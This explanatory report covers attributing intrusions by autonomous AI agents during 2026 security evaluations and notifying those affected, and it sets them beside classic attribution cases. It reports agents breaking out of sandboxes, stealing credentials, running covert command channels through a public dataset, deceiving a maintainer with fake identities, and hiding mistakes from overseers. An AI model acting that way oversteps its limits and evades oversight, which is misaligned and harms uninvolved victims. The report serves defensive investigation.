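# Attributing intrusions to autonomous AI agents and notifying those affected

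## What an intrusion by an AI agent is, and who is affected

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced that an intruder had broken into part of its production infrastructure, the computers that run its live service. The intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, the passwords, keys and tokens that give access to computer systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI agent had driven the attack "end to end". The company did not know which model the agent ran on or whose agent it was. It fixed the vulnerabilities, brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement. Five days later OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced that its own models had carried out the attack during a test.

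An intrusion is any access to a computer system, account or store of data without the owner's permission. After an intrusion is discovered, investigators try to establish who or what carried it out and who is responsible for it, and they state how confident they are, a process known as attribution. Someone also has to notify the organisations and people affected. AI agents complicate both tasks because there may be no person who wanted the attack, and the company that started the agent may not know that it reached anyone else's systems.

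### Agents and the records they leave

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop. The model chooses an action, uses a software tool such as a command line or a web browser, reads the result and decides what to do next. A language model only produces text, so it needs software around it, called a harness, to pass it a task, run the commands it writes and return the output. For example, if the model writes a command to list the files on a machine, the harness runs the command and returns the list. The cycle can repeat thousands of times with nobody watching. The model and harness are separate pieces of software, and one harness can often drive models from several companies. Hugging Face could therefore report that the intruder's harness looked like one for security research without knowing which model it was running.

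An agent's operator is the person or organisation that sets it running. The operator may be the laboratory (the company that developed the model), a customer, a government tester or a criminal. A careful operator runs the agent's commands in a sandbox, a computing environment that should keep the agent cut off from other systems. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes OpenAI's sandboxes as virtual computers in the cloud that limit the code a model can run and how far its actions can reach beyond them. The agents that reached Hugging Face got out through the sandboxes' one deliberate opening, a connection to an internal server from which agents could install software packages.

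The operator of an agent can keep a transcript, the stored record of its instructions, written reasoning, commands and results. The victim has only logs, which are the records computers keep automatically of events such as logins, connections and commands. Hugging Face used a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct the intrusion into its systems. Investigators search logs for indicators of compromise, which are details such as an address, file or account name that show a particular intruder was present. Logs don't record why the intruder acted. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which the model wrote in its reasoning that publishing a malicious software package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then persuaded itself that the internet it was using was simulated. The logs of the company whose credentials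 it later took would not have shown this reasoning.

An intruder who controls a machine remotely needs a channel for sending instructions and collecting results. This channel is called command and control, or C2, and it doesn't have to be a direct connection. In its technical report on the July intrusion, OpenAI describes agents that left their commands in a public dataset on Hugging Face's platform. A script on the compromised machines checked the dataset every five seconds, ran any new commands and uploaded the results to the same place. Someone watching that traffic would have seen Hugging Face's machines exchanging files with Hugging Face, and no address belonging to the attacker.

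### How a security test reaches real systems

The best-documented intrusions of 2026 began in cybersecurity evaluations, which test how well a model can hack. Laboratories run them before releasing a model to work out what safeguards it needs. In a common format called "capture the flag", the tester sets up a network of simulated machines, hides secret information (the flag) on one of them and gives the agent a fictional scenario. In one of Anthropic's tests, the agent played an employee attacking the internal systems of a made-up company. The agent has to break in and bring back the flag, but it isn't told how. Some tasks are very hard. ExploitGym, the test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, has 898 tasks, and before the incident OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of them. If an agent keeps going after the intended routes fail, it will start trying others.

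Testers switch off many of the safeguards that protect the public, because the tests are meant to find the upper limit of a model's capabilities and the safeguards would hide it. A commercial model normally runs with classifiers, which are separate filters that detect and block dangerous activity, and its developer also trains it to refuse certain tasks. When OpenAI (2026) tested the models that reached Hugging Face, it ran them without production classifiers and with reduced refusals. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, dropped the classifiers and the usual monitoring but kept the models' safety training.

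Protection then depends on containment, which failed in different ways. OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the package server. Anthropic's agents were told they had no internet access, but the test environment of Irregular, an outside evaluation company, had a live connection by mistake. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the same problem at Irregular led to three break-ins by Google's Gemini model. In that test, and in one of Anthropic's, the invented target had the same name as something real on the internet.

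The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, no agent escaped a sandbox, but in 10 of 122 runs agents acted against real people and organisations without the testers' approval. All these cases count as acting outside containment, meaning that an agent reaches systems its operator did not intend it to reach, whether or not it broke a barrier. An operator that searches its records only for broken barriers will miss many such cases.

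Four laboratories have disclosed incidents. OpenAI did so on 21 July, 4 August and 16 September 2026. Constantin's *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (2026) reported the August disclosure, which came on the same day as AISI's, and Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026) reported the September one. Anthropic disclosed incidents on 30 July, 9 September and 9 October, the last time in its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Meta did so on 5 August, the date of CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*, and Google on 18 September.

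Much larger numbers are in circulation, but they include more than intrusions. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in late September, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of incidents. That total includes failed attempts and tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and most of the incidents had caused no known harm. Several of the incidents OpenAI disclosed on 16 September involved models concealing mistakes or leaving messages for one another, with no outside victim. In some of the cases Anthropic disclosed in October, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, which is an intrusion by any definition. In others, it used link-shortening services to get around limits in its own web-fetching tool, which does not appear to have breached anyone's system.

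### Four kinds of attacker

A victim that has only its logs must consider four kinds of attacker. The first is a human at a keyboard, who types a command, reads the result and decides what to type next. The second is a prewritten script, which runs at machine speed through steps its author fixed in advance and can handle only the situations the author foresaw. The third is an AI agent carrying out an attack for a person who wanted the break-in. It also works at machine speed, but it adapts as it goes. The fourth is an agent acting outside containment, whose operator gave it some other task and never meant it to access the victim's systems.

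People, scripts and AI agents leave overlapping traces because they use the same methods. Gemini got into one company by guessing passwords, which people and scripts have done for decades. One of Anthropic's models scanned roughly 9,000 targets before it found a weak one, as a script would. The most serious of AISI's cases looked entirely like the work of a person. An agent researched the maintainers of an open-source project, created fake identities to press one of them into approving malicious code, and edited its earlier activity when someone challenged it in public. Constantin compares this to a human attacker's playbook. A single intrusion can also involve both an agent and a script. On Hugging Face's machines, an agent installed an ordinary script that checked for new commands every five seconds.

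The four kinds differ in who made the decisions, which the traffic may not reveal. The hardest two to tell apart are an agent working for an attacker and an agent outside containment. The same model in the same harness could issue the same commands in both cases, and the difference would lie in the operator's instructions, which the victim cannot see. In its notice of 16 July, Hugging Face said the unknown model might be either a "jailbroken" commercial one, whose user had got around its safeguards, or an open-weight one, which anyone can download and run without restrictions. Both explanations were reasonable, and both suggest a person who wanted the attack, but the intrusion came from a laboratory's own test.

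Somebody had still given the agents that attacked Hugging Face a hacking task and lowered their safeguards. OpenAI describes the agents' dangerous actions as ones "that no human directed", which is a fair description of how they came to attack Hugging Face. How far a person directed an agent is therefore a matter of degree, and an investigator has to establish separately who chose the task, the target and the methods.

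### The parties to an incident

A typical case involves more parties than an intruder and a victim.

| Party | Part in the incident | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Developed the model, and often operates the agent too | OpenAI, in the Hugging Face intrusion |
| Outside evaluation company | Builds or runs the test for the laboratory | Irregular, in tests of models from Anthropic, Google and Meta |
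| Direct victim | Owns the systems that the agent broke into | Hugging Face |
| Stepping-stone service | Hosts an account, application or tool that the agent used along the way | Modal, a cloud company whose customer's application became a base for the attack on Hugging Face |
| People whose data the agent read or exposed | May have no dealings with the laboratory at all | The ChatGPT users behind 53 images that OpenAI's agents leaked online, as Mills reported |

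The last three are affected third parties, meaning organisations or people outside the laboratory whose systems, accounts or data an agent touched without permission. The ChatGPT users were OpenAI's customers, but they were still outside the company. Identifying everyone affected takes care because a service and its customer are separate parties, and a message to one may never reach the other. OpenAI's agents used four accounts on four outside services during the Hugging Face intrusion. They used one as a relay and another to store data, and only read from the other two. The storage account belonged to a user of a company that OpenAI calls Organization 1, and investigators found no sign of harm to that company beyond the use of the account. Modal has confirmed that its platform was sound, although an agent had taken control of a customer's container running on it.

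Agents also hit parties they did not target. The malicious package in Anthropic's test stayed on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One was a security company's scanner, which routinely checks such packages for malware. The agent collected the company's credentials and used them to get further into its infrastructure. The security company was therefore a direct victim, and PyPI was the stepping stone.

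Other people lose no data but still have reason to want an explanation, such as the maintainer whom AISI's agent tried to deceive and the real people on whom, according to Constantin, the agent based its fake accounts. AISI worked with GitHub, which hosts the project, to notify the users the agent had interacted with. The maker of a faulty product needs a different kind of message. OpenAI, for example, reported the flaws in its package server to the vendor, JFrog, so that JFrog could fix them for everyone else.

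### Who did it, and who needs to know

The questions of who carried out an intrusion and who needs to know about it are hard to answer separately, even though the first looks like a question for engineers and the second like one for lawyers.

Data-breach laws commonly require an organisation to tell regulators, and sometimes the people whose data leaked, by a deadline that runs from awareness, the point at which it knows enough about the incident. An organisation that hasn't noticed a breach never reaches that point, so it cannot notify anyone, including its customers. For example, the earliest incidents in Anthropic's July disclosure date from April. Anthropic contacted the three affected organisations on 27 July, and the two it reached had not detected the activity. One of the incidents had exposed a database containing several hundred rows of production data.

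The Australian government took about as long to learn of a breach. In June, OpenAI's agents broke into a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and officials found out almost three months later (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). The agents did not access individuals' medical records, but the government could not verify that or reassure anyone until it knew of the breach.

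Attribution also helps identify whom to notify, because the operator's records can show everywhere the agent went, while a victim's logs mostly cover its own network. When OpenAI reviewed its models' activity, it found publicly exposed credentials that agents had used on other services, including a few accounts from other evaluations, and began notifying the owners of those services.

Hugging Face had the opposite problem, since it knew about the breach but could not identify the intruder. It reasonably treated the breach as a crime. When OpenAI came forward, The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said the company strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. OpenAI had not known who the intruder was either. On 17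 July, the day after the public notice, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

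## What earlier investigations of cyberattacks teach about naming the attacker

Investigators had been tracing cyberattacks for decades before AI agents carried any out. They learned early that "who did it?" can have several correct answers. In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, an essay for the Hoover Institution, Lin uses an invented case to separate these answers. Someone attacks a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The attack traffic comes from a computer in Arkansas whose owner, Karen, is 84 and has nothing to do with it. An intruder named George, working from Greece, has taken over her computer. He is a Chinese citizen who belongs to a Russian crime group. The group's leader recently had dinner with a friend in Russian intelligence, who complained about the San Francisco facility but never mentioned hacking.

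### The machine, the person and the responsible party

An investigator could name a machine (Karen's computer, or George's behind it), the person who started the intrusion (George), or the party ultimately responsible, which might be George alone, a crime group or a government. According to Lin, which answer matters depends on the goal. An administrator watching files disappear needs to find the machine and block it. A prosecutor needs a person to charge. A government that wants to deter the next attack needs to identify the responsible party, because a crime group or another government could easily replace George.

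Even finding the machine behind an attack can be hard. *Untangling Attribution* (Clark and Landau, 2011) describes multi-stage attacks, in which an intruder breaks into one computer, uses it to attack a second, and uses the second to attack a third. The main clue is the IP address, the number the network uses to deliver data. A sender can forge it, but then the replies don't reach the sender, so forgery is mostly useful for flooding a target with junk traffic. Investigators can therefore trace an intrusion back from one address to the next. At each step they may need help from a computer's innocent owner or from a country that has no interest in helping, and the records they need may not last long.

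Investigators can trace an intrusion to a computer, but as a senior FBI official told Landau, "you're not looking for a computer; you're looking for a person." Logs may show that someone used an employee's password without showing that the employee typed it. Naming the responsible party also requires deciding what counts as responsibility. Lin borrows a scale from the cyber-conflict scholar Jason Healey for a state's part in an attack. At the lowest level, the state forbids hacking but can't stop it. At successively higher levels, it tolerates attacks, encourages them, directs them, and carries them out itself. Forensic work can help place a state on the scale, but people still have to decide how high a state must be before it has to answer for the attack.

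### What an AI agent adds

Lin mentions in passing that the perpetrator might be a program someone had set to run autonomously. An AI agent may break in while nobody is at a keyboard. An investigator has to identify the model and the harness separately, then the operator and the instruction the operator gave, which may not have called for the break-in.

Clark and Landau write that machines act only on behalf of some "agent", meaning a person or organisation, and that this agent must be held accountable. Their rule can still be applied to the July intrusion, where the accountable organisation was OpenAI. It is much less useful for establishing motive, since nobody at OpenAI had chosen Hugging Face as a target. Lin's account is similarly limited because it separates accidents from malicious incidents at the outset, and attribution usually becomes a concern only after investigators have found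 foul play. If an AI agent steals credentials to finish a test, the theft looks malicious in the victim's logs, but the agent's operator may sincerely call it an accident.

Some of Lin's examples about people are closer to the case of an AI agent. In a decentralised organisation, a leader may state a goal and leave subordinates to pursue it. A subordinate may then do something that seems to serve the goal but the leader considers excessive, which makes responsibility hard to assign. In another example, a warship fires a missile at a foreign vessel, and the warship's government insists that the captain acted alone. Lin puts the burden of proof on the government, which could hand over the captain's orders, the ship's messages and the recordings from the bridge. A laboratory has comparable evidence in its agent's instructions and transcripts.

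### Attribution as a graded judgement

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) argues that attribution is a matter of degree, although people often treat it as a problem that investigators either solve or fail to solve. In its account, investigators reduce their uncertainty by working on three levels. At the tactical level, they ask how the intrusion worked, including how the intruder got in and which servers and programs the intruder used. At the operational level, they ask what kind of operation it was, and they combine the technical findings with other information, such as the political situation, to develop competing explanations. At the strategic level, they ask who was responsible and why, and what the response should be.

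Rid and Buchanan call their model of attribution the Q Model, mainly because it consists of questions. They avoided a checklist because the analysts they consulted thought every case took its own course. An investigation usually begins with an indicator of compromise, but it can begin with an intelligence tip and work down to the technical details. Certainty tends to fall as the questions get broader. For example, a log may show exactly how an intruder entered a network but contain no evidence of the motive.

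Many clues to an attacker's identity come from human habits. Hacking groups reuse servers and code, work regular hours, make mistakes and leave words of their own language in their programs. Rid and Buchanan warn that working hours and language are easy to fake, and an AI agent has no regular working hours.

Investigators do better with a wider range of sources, a range that intelligence officers call aperture. In 1998 intruders took data from the Pentagon, NASA and other American institutions in a campaign known as Moonlight Maze. Investigators began with the digital traces, then added intercepted communications, human sources and past overhead images of suspected buildings, which they checked for newly installed communications equipment. They attributed the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. Rid and Buchanan conclude that states with strong intelligence agencies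 have the widest aperture. In the disclosed AI cases, the most informative source was the operator's own records, so a laboratory could know more about an intrusion than any government did.

### The Morris worm, 1988

Programmers were losing control of their programs long before language models existed. In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. The Second Circuit's appeal ruling, *United States v. Morris* (1991), describes the purpose as demonstrating how poor network security was. Morris meant the worm to use little computing time and escape notice.

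The worm checked whether each computer already had a copy, to keep copies from piling up. Morris worried that programmers would protect their machines by making them falsely report a copy, so the worm copied itself anyway every seventh time a computer reported one. He badly underestimated how often the worm would make this check. Computers crashed or froze at universities, military sites and medical research facilities, and dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000.

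Morris had released the worm from a computer at MIT to hide its origin. When he saw what was happening, he contacted a friend at Harvard, and they sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm and prevent reinfection. The network route was clogged, so the message arrived too late to help. A laboratory whose agent has escaped similarly has information the victims need and must find a way to reach them.

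A jury convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and he received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. The law applied to anyone who "intentionally accesses" certain computers without authorisation and thereby causes a loss of $1,000 or more. Morris argued that the government also had to prove he intended to cause the loss. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the government had to prove only that he meant to get in. It reasoned that an earlier version of the law had put "knowingly" before both the access and the damage, while the 1986 version put "intentionally" before the access alone.

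Congress has since divided the clause into three offences. The first, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA)*, is knowingly transmitting a program or command and intentionally causing damage. The other two, listed in teaching slides from the University of Illinois, both require intentional unauthorised access. One applies when that access recklessly causes damage, and the other when it causes damage and loss, even without recklessness.

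The ruling in *Morris* is a poor guide to cases where an agent acts outside containment. Morris built the worm to enter other people's computers and misjudged only the consequences, whereas OpenAI did not mean its agents to enter Hugging Face's systems. The court noted that Congress had chosen the word "intentionally" to exclude "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access. A laboratory could argue that its agents' access was of that kind, but the ruling doesn't settle whether a company that gave its agents a hacking task and lowered their safeguards can rely on that argument.

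### Solar Sunrise, 1998

In February 1998, as the United States prepared for possible military action against Iraq, intruders began breaking into unclassified US military computers. The FBI's *Solar Sunrise Computer Intrusion* (1998), a memo to all its field offices, reported that the scale and timing of the intrusions had raised major concerns. DVIDS's *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers*, from the US military's news service, quotes John Hamre, then deputy secretary of defense, on the fear that they might be related to the planned operations in the Gulf. According to The IT Law Wiki, investigators saw related activity in Germany, France, Israel, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates, and the Defense Department called the attack the "most organized and systematic" it had faced.

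The intruders turned out to be two teenagers in California. Another FBI memo, *Solar Sunrise*, records that agents obtained a court order to intercept data and used what they found to get a search warrant. They searched the teenagers' homes on 25 February. Both confessed in front of their parents and told the agents about a hacker in Israel. According to a document quoted by the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified American records, the Californians were working under the direction of this third teenager.

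Hamre said that after about a week officials thought the intruders were probably hackers, but the overseas traffic left them unsure. Iraq was a suspect because the Gulf build-up gave it a motive, but the timing was a coincidence. The officials' suspicion was reasonable, much as Hugging Face's first guesses about its intruder were.

### APT1 and Olympic Destroyer

Investigators can make a strong attribution from clues that are each weak on their own. In 2013 the American security company Mandiant published a report on a group it called APT1, which had been spying on a wide range of organisations since 2006. Lin uses the report as a worked example because it covers the machines, the people and the responsible party.

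Mandiant began with the email addresses, file names and command-and-control servers used by the group it called APT1. Much of the traffic came from IP addresses belonging to internet providers in Shanghai, and most of the intruders' remote-desktop sessions used a simplified Chinese keyboard setting. Mandiant also searched the web for the email addresses the intruders had used to register domains. It built profiles of several individuals, though it was much less sure of their real names. It then compared the group with Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. The unit had a similar mission and resources, was in the same part of Shanghai, and recruited English speakers trained in network security. A memo showed that state-owned China Telecom had provided the unit with special fibre-optic lines. The industries APT1 spied on matched those China considered strategic.

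Mandiant had high confidence that APT1 should be associated with the unit. It also stated the alternative, that another secret and well-funded organisation of Chinese speakers had run the same kind of campaign for years just outside the unit's gates. The US Justice Department added evidence in 2014 when it indicted five of the unit's officers. Rid and Buchanan report that the intruders had set their servers to stop checking for instructions at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, which matched business hours in Shanghai.

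Lin explains the reasoning with a comparison to radar. Suppose three radars each report a target that isn't there 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong at once less than 3% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027). This calculation doesn't hold if one cause can produce all three errors. In attribution, an attacker who plants several false clues is such a cause.

During the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware that became known as Olympic Destroyer knocked out the Games' website and wireless network. Parts of it resembled earlier work by Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group. Many Windows programs contain a little-known record of the tools used to build them. Researchers at Kaspersky, a Russian security company, found that the record in Olympic Destroyer exactly matched one from Lazarus malware, which seemed to prove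 that Lazarus was responsible. When they compared the record with the rest of the program, however, they saw that it listed older tools than those actually used, because someone had copied it from a Lazarus file. In 2020 the United States charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks.

The forgery failed because it contradicted something the forger had not thought to change. Investigators who stopped at the match would have confidently blamed North Korea, and finding more similarities to Lazarus would only have made them more certain.

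### Stating confidence and testing rival explanations

American intelligence agencies follow the analytic standards in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which assigns probabilities to words of likelihood: "likely" means 55 to 80%, "very likely" 80 to 95% and "almost certainly" 95 to 99%. Confidence is separate and describes the quality of the evidence behind a judgement. Someone who has tested a coin thoroughly can say with high confidence that the chance of heads is 50%. The directive forbids analysts to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

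Lin quotes the intelligence community's definitions of three confidence levels. High confidence generally means that the information is high-quality or that the question allows a solid judgement. A high-confidence judgement may still be wrong. Moderate confidence means that the information is plausible and comes from credible sources but lacks the quality or corroboration for a higher rating. Low confidence means that the information is questionable, fragmentary or poorly corroborated, or that the analysts seriously doubt its sources.

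Investigators of an intrusion by an AI agent need to rate their confidence separately for each thing they try to identify. Hugging Face was sure that its intruder was an agent but could not name the model, and a single rating for the whole attribution would have hidden that difference.

How confident an investigator needs to be depends on the action that will follow. Lin observes that policymakers want more confidence before a military strike than before a diplomatic protest, and that high confidence is hard to reach quickly. By the same reasoning, a laboratory can privately warn a possible victim on evidence that would be far too weak for a public accusation.

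To choose between explanations, many analysts use a method that Richards Heuer developed at the CIA, the analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst lists every plausible explanation, lists the evidence, and asks how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation. Evidence that fits all of them is no help in choosing, however striking it looks. The analyst then tries to disprove explanations, provisionally keeps the one with the least evidence against it, and checks whether the result would change if a key piece of evidence turned out to be false. Applied in hindsight to Solar Sunrise, the method gives a table like this:

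| Evidence | Iraq did it | Independent hackers did it |
|---|---|---|
| The intrusions coincided with preparations for war | Fits | Fits, as a coincidence |
| Some activity appeared in other countries | Fits | Fits, since hackers also route traffic abroad |
| The tools were only moderately sophisticated | Fits poorly | Fits |
| Intercepted data led to two homes in California | Fits very poorly | Fits |

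The facts in the top two rows worried officials most, but they barely help distinguish the explanations. The exact match in Olympic Destroyer had the same weakness, because it fitted both an attack by Lazarus and an attempt to frame Lazarus. But the matching part did not fit the rest of the program, which was strong evidence against Lazarus.

Analysts using this method can choose only among the explanations they have listed, so in a case involving an AI agent, the list needs to include a test that went wrong as well as an attack that somebody intended. Rid and Buchanan recommend that senior staff probe the analysts' conclusions for weak assumptions and groupthink, and that a separate team repeat the whole analysis if the stakes are high enough. The security company TrendAI says in its *Threat Attribution Framework* that its analysts first group related incidents under a temporary label and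 decide on a final name later. This makes an early guess less likely to shape how they read the evidence.

### The objection that the evidence stays secret

Governments that publicly blame someone for a cyberattack often withhold much of their evidence. After hackers attacked Sony Pictures in 2014, the US government blamed North Korea. Critics called the published evidence weak and pointed instead to a disgruntled insider. Lin quotes a security expert who said that nobody should accuse a foreign state without evidence that would stand up in court.

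Governments answer that publishing their evidence would expose their sources and methods. In the Sony case, the evidence reportedly included data from monitoring tools that the United States had already placed in networks an adversary might use. Lin adds that a criminal court's standard of proof is wrong for national security because leaders may have to act on incomplete information. In the 1949 Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice held that a state could rely more freely on circumstantial evidence when another state controlled the territory where the proof was.

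This is a fair defence of acting on secret evidence, but it gives outsiders little reason to believe the accusation. Lin largely accepts this point and expects governments to have to reveal more over time. Eichensehr (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution*, goes further and argues that legal standards should govern public accusations against states. Rid and Buchanan think openness also benefits the accuser because it makes the accusation more credible, lets other researchers correct and extend the analysis, and helps other organisations defend themselves.

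Private companies have often published more than governments. Eichensehr finds in *Decentralized Cyberattack Attribution* that attributions from outside government are often faster and more detailed. Lin cautions that security companies use these reports as marketing, so they gain from publishing before their competitors.

In the AI disclosures of 2026, unlike in the usual case, the organisations holding the evidence were admitting to intrusions of their own. Lin points out that analysts still have to establish how far a claim of responsibility extends. Hugging Face could check OpenAI's account against its own logs, but organisations that never noticed an intrusion have little to go on at first beyond the laboratory's account of what its agent did.

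A warning can be useful without proof. Google warns users when it believes a government has broken into their accounts, but it doesn't share its evidence because the details would help the attackers. Users can still change their passwords. A company that has to tell customers or a regulator what an intruder took needs more detail, starting with the addresses, account names and times that would let it search its logs.

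## Telling an agent from a human or a script by the traces it leaves

A victim that finds thousands of commands in its logs can be fairly sure a machine sent them, but that machine may not have been running an AI agent. Programs that guess passwords or scan networks have been faster than people for decades, and they are faster than agents too. According to the security software company Elastic, the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face involved about 17,600 actions over roughly four days, or about three a minute. A password-guessing script can make more than three guesses a second.

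Speed and volume therefore show only that an attack was automated. In *AI agent at the wheel*, Michael Clark (2026) of the security company Sysdig asks a more useful question, which is whether someone wrote the commands before the attack or the attacker composed them during it.

Investigators can sometimes tell from logs whether an intruder was an agent, a human or a script. If a command contains a password that the intruder could not have known until a minute earlier, something was reading the results of earlier commands. The intruder's response to a failed step also helps, because a person or an agent can read the error and try something that a script's author would not have foreseen.

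Humans and agents both adapt, so pace is more useful for telling them apart. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which looks at how outsiders could detect AI systems that have slipped out of control, proposes timing as evidence. It says autonomous AI can run thousands of tasks in milliseconds, while a person directing an AI works more slowly because they wait for each result before issuing the next command. That speed is realistic for a script, but not for a language model that has to read each result and write a reply. Akamai, which sells protection for websites, found gaps of two to three seconds between the mouse actions of browsing agents. If a long command responds to the last result and arrives ten seconds after it, few people could have typed it in that time, and a script would probably have sent it sooner.

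### The intrusion of 10 May 2026

Sysdig's best-known case shows how an analyst applies this reasoning and where it can go wrong. On 10 May 2026 an intruder used a known flaw to enter a computer running marimo, a program for writing and running Python code in a web browser, and took two cloud credentials. The intruder used them to fetch a key from Amazon's cloud service for storing secrets. The key gave access to an SSH bastion, a gateway computer that lets staff log in to an internal network. In eight short sessions there, the intruder copied the structure and contents of an internal database. Clark concluded from four signs that an AI agent had composed the commands on the gateway.

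One sign of an agent was an apparent guess about the database. The intruder asked for a list of its tables, copied one called "credential", and then copied six tables at once. Nothing on the gateway identified which application used the database. The six names resemble those in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, except that Langflow has no "credential" table. Clark argues that a script prepared for a known target would not have included a table that didn't belong there. A script prepared for any target would more likely have copied everything. A human would have looked at the list and picked the interesting names.

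The intruder may have read the name "credential" from the list instead of guessing it. The request for the list came eight seconds before the supposed guess, which was enough time for an agent to read the name and use it. But the listing command, as Sysdig printed it, has badly nested quotation marks that would have made the database return an error instead of a list. "Credential" was probably a guess if the intruder sent the command in that form, but probably not if the mistake was introduced during publication. Sysdig published the commands without their results, so readers can't tell which happened.

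The second piece of evidence was a comment, a line that the computer ignores, at the start of one block of commands. It was in Chinese and meant "See what else we can do." Scripts often contain comments, but those usually explain what the code does, and this one sounds like a plan made on the spot. People rarely type comments at a command line because nobody will read them, but a person who pasted in commands from a chatbot could easily include one.

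Clark rules out a human because the same key arrived from six different addresses at a "sub-second cadence". But the timestamps show a slower pace. There were eight sessions in 113 seconds, or about one every 14 seconds, and the five commands with published times came 8 to 22 seconds apart. Elsewhere the same article gives a rate of one block every 10 seconds. The six addresses don't rule out a human either, because the intruder was sending traffic through Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs small programs on computers around the world. This could change the address from one connection to the next whether or not a human was writing the commands.

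The commands also seemed designed to produce output for a program to read. They printed a row of dashes between results, cut long results off after 10 to 40 lines, and turned off paging, which pauses output until the reader presses the space bar. They discarded error messages, and one command bundled six database queries. A human at a keyboard sees a new prompt after each command and doesn't need the dashes. A script runs commands chosen in advance and usually saves the full output to a file. An agent's harness has to feed the results back to a model, which can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so short, clearly divided output is useful.

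Clark thinks a well-made human script could contain any one of these features, but that all five together make AI "a clear-cut answer". The combination is weaker evidence than he claims, because the need to keep the output short and easy to split explains most of the features. One of the five is also overstated. According to the article, every command discarded its error messages, but two of the database commands reproduced there added the errors to the output.

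Finally, the intruder kept reusing information from the results of earlier commands. It read a database password from a file and used it in the next queries. It took the name of the secret that held the SSH key from a list Amazon's service had returned about 20 seconds earlier. A simple script could not have contained these values, though Clark accepts that a more elaborate one could have extracted them. Reuse is therefore good evidence that something was reading the results, but human intruders do this all the time, so reuse alone can't show whether the reader was a person or a model.

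### How well the report holds up

The timetable in Clark's article puts the first use of the stolen cloud credentials 48 minutes after the marimo session ended and 62 minutes after the theft began. The text, however, describes a "four-minute gap" between the theft and the first use, and takes it as a sign that the intruder was moving the credentials from one set of tools to another. It may describe the wrong interval, since four minutes passed between the first use and the first login to the gateway. Forty-eight minutes is long enough for a person to look through the credentials and decide what to do with them, so the agent may have run only the last part of the attack, after someone had chosen the target.

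The whole attack took 68 minutes and 39 seconds from the first connection to the last command. The article also wrongly puts it at under an hour, while The Hacker News (2026) correctly reported "a little over an hour".

Sysdig sells products that detect attacks like this one, so it benefits when agent attacks look new and alarming. It presented the May case as its first capture of an intrusion driven by an AI agent. In a later roundup, it described a case it calls JADEPUFFER as the first documented ransomware attack run entirely by an agent. Sysdig's commercial interest is a reason to check its claims, and readers can do so because it published the commands and times.

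It is also unclear whether the intrusion had a victim. Clark never says whether the computers belonged to a working organisation or were decoys, which defenders set up to attract and record intruders. The Hacker News notes that earlier attackers had used the same marimo flaw against decoys. A near-complete record of an intruder's commands is also easier to get from a decoy than from an ordinary company, which may log that someone connected to a database but not what they typed. If these computers were decoys, there was nobody to notify, and actual victims may lack the detailed records the analysis depends on.

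An agent is still the most likely explanation for the sessions on the gateway. The intruder reacted to results, which a simple script can't do, and issued a long command about every 10 seconds, in a style typical of language models. A person working by hand would struggle to keep that up for two minutes. A person copying text between the gateway and a chatbot would leave almost the same commands, so only the pace is evidence against that explanation. It is much harder to tell from the evidence who ran the earlier stages.

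### The intrusion of 29 May 2026

In Sysdig's second case, an intruder entered through the same flaw in marimo and broke out of a container, an isolated environment for running one application, onto its host computer. The intruder then copied stored passwords and keys from the cluster, the group of computers running the organisation's containers. *Agentic threat actor hits the orchestration plane* (Clark, 2026) relies on two signs, which it describes as independent. The intruder's commands looked machine-made, and its software read text that a person would have missed. This text included an instruction planted in an error message, which the intruder followed by contacting the address it mentioned. The software also repeated back hidden text that a person would not have seen on a normal terminal.

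The planted instruction suggests that this target was a decoy, or at least that defenders had prepared it for intruders. The instruction is better evidence of an agent than anything in the first case, because an agent reads everything a server returns, while a person would probably skip an odd line in an error message. But a simple program that contacts every address it finds might have done the same, and Sysdig didn't publish the instruction's wording. The hidden text is weaker evidence because any program that copies its input would have repeated it.

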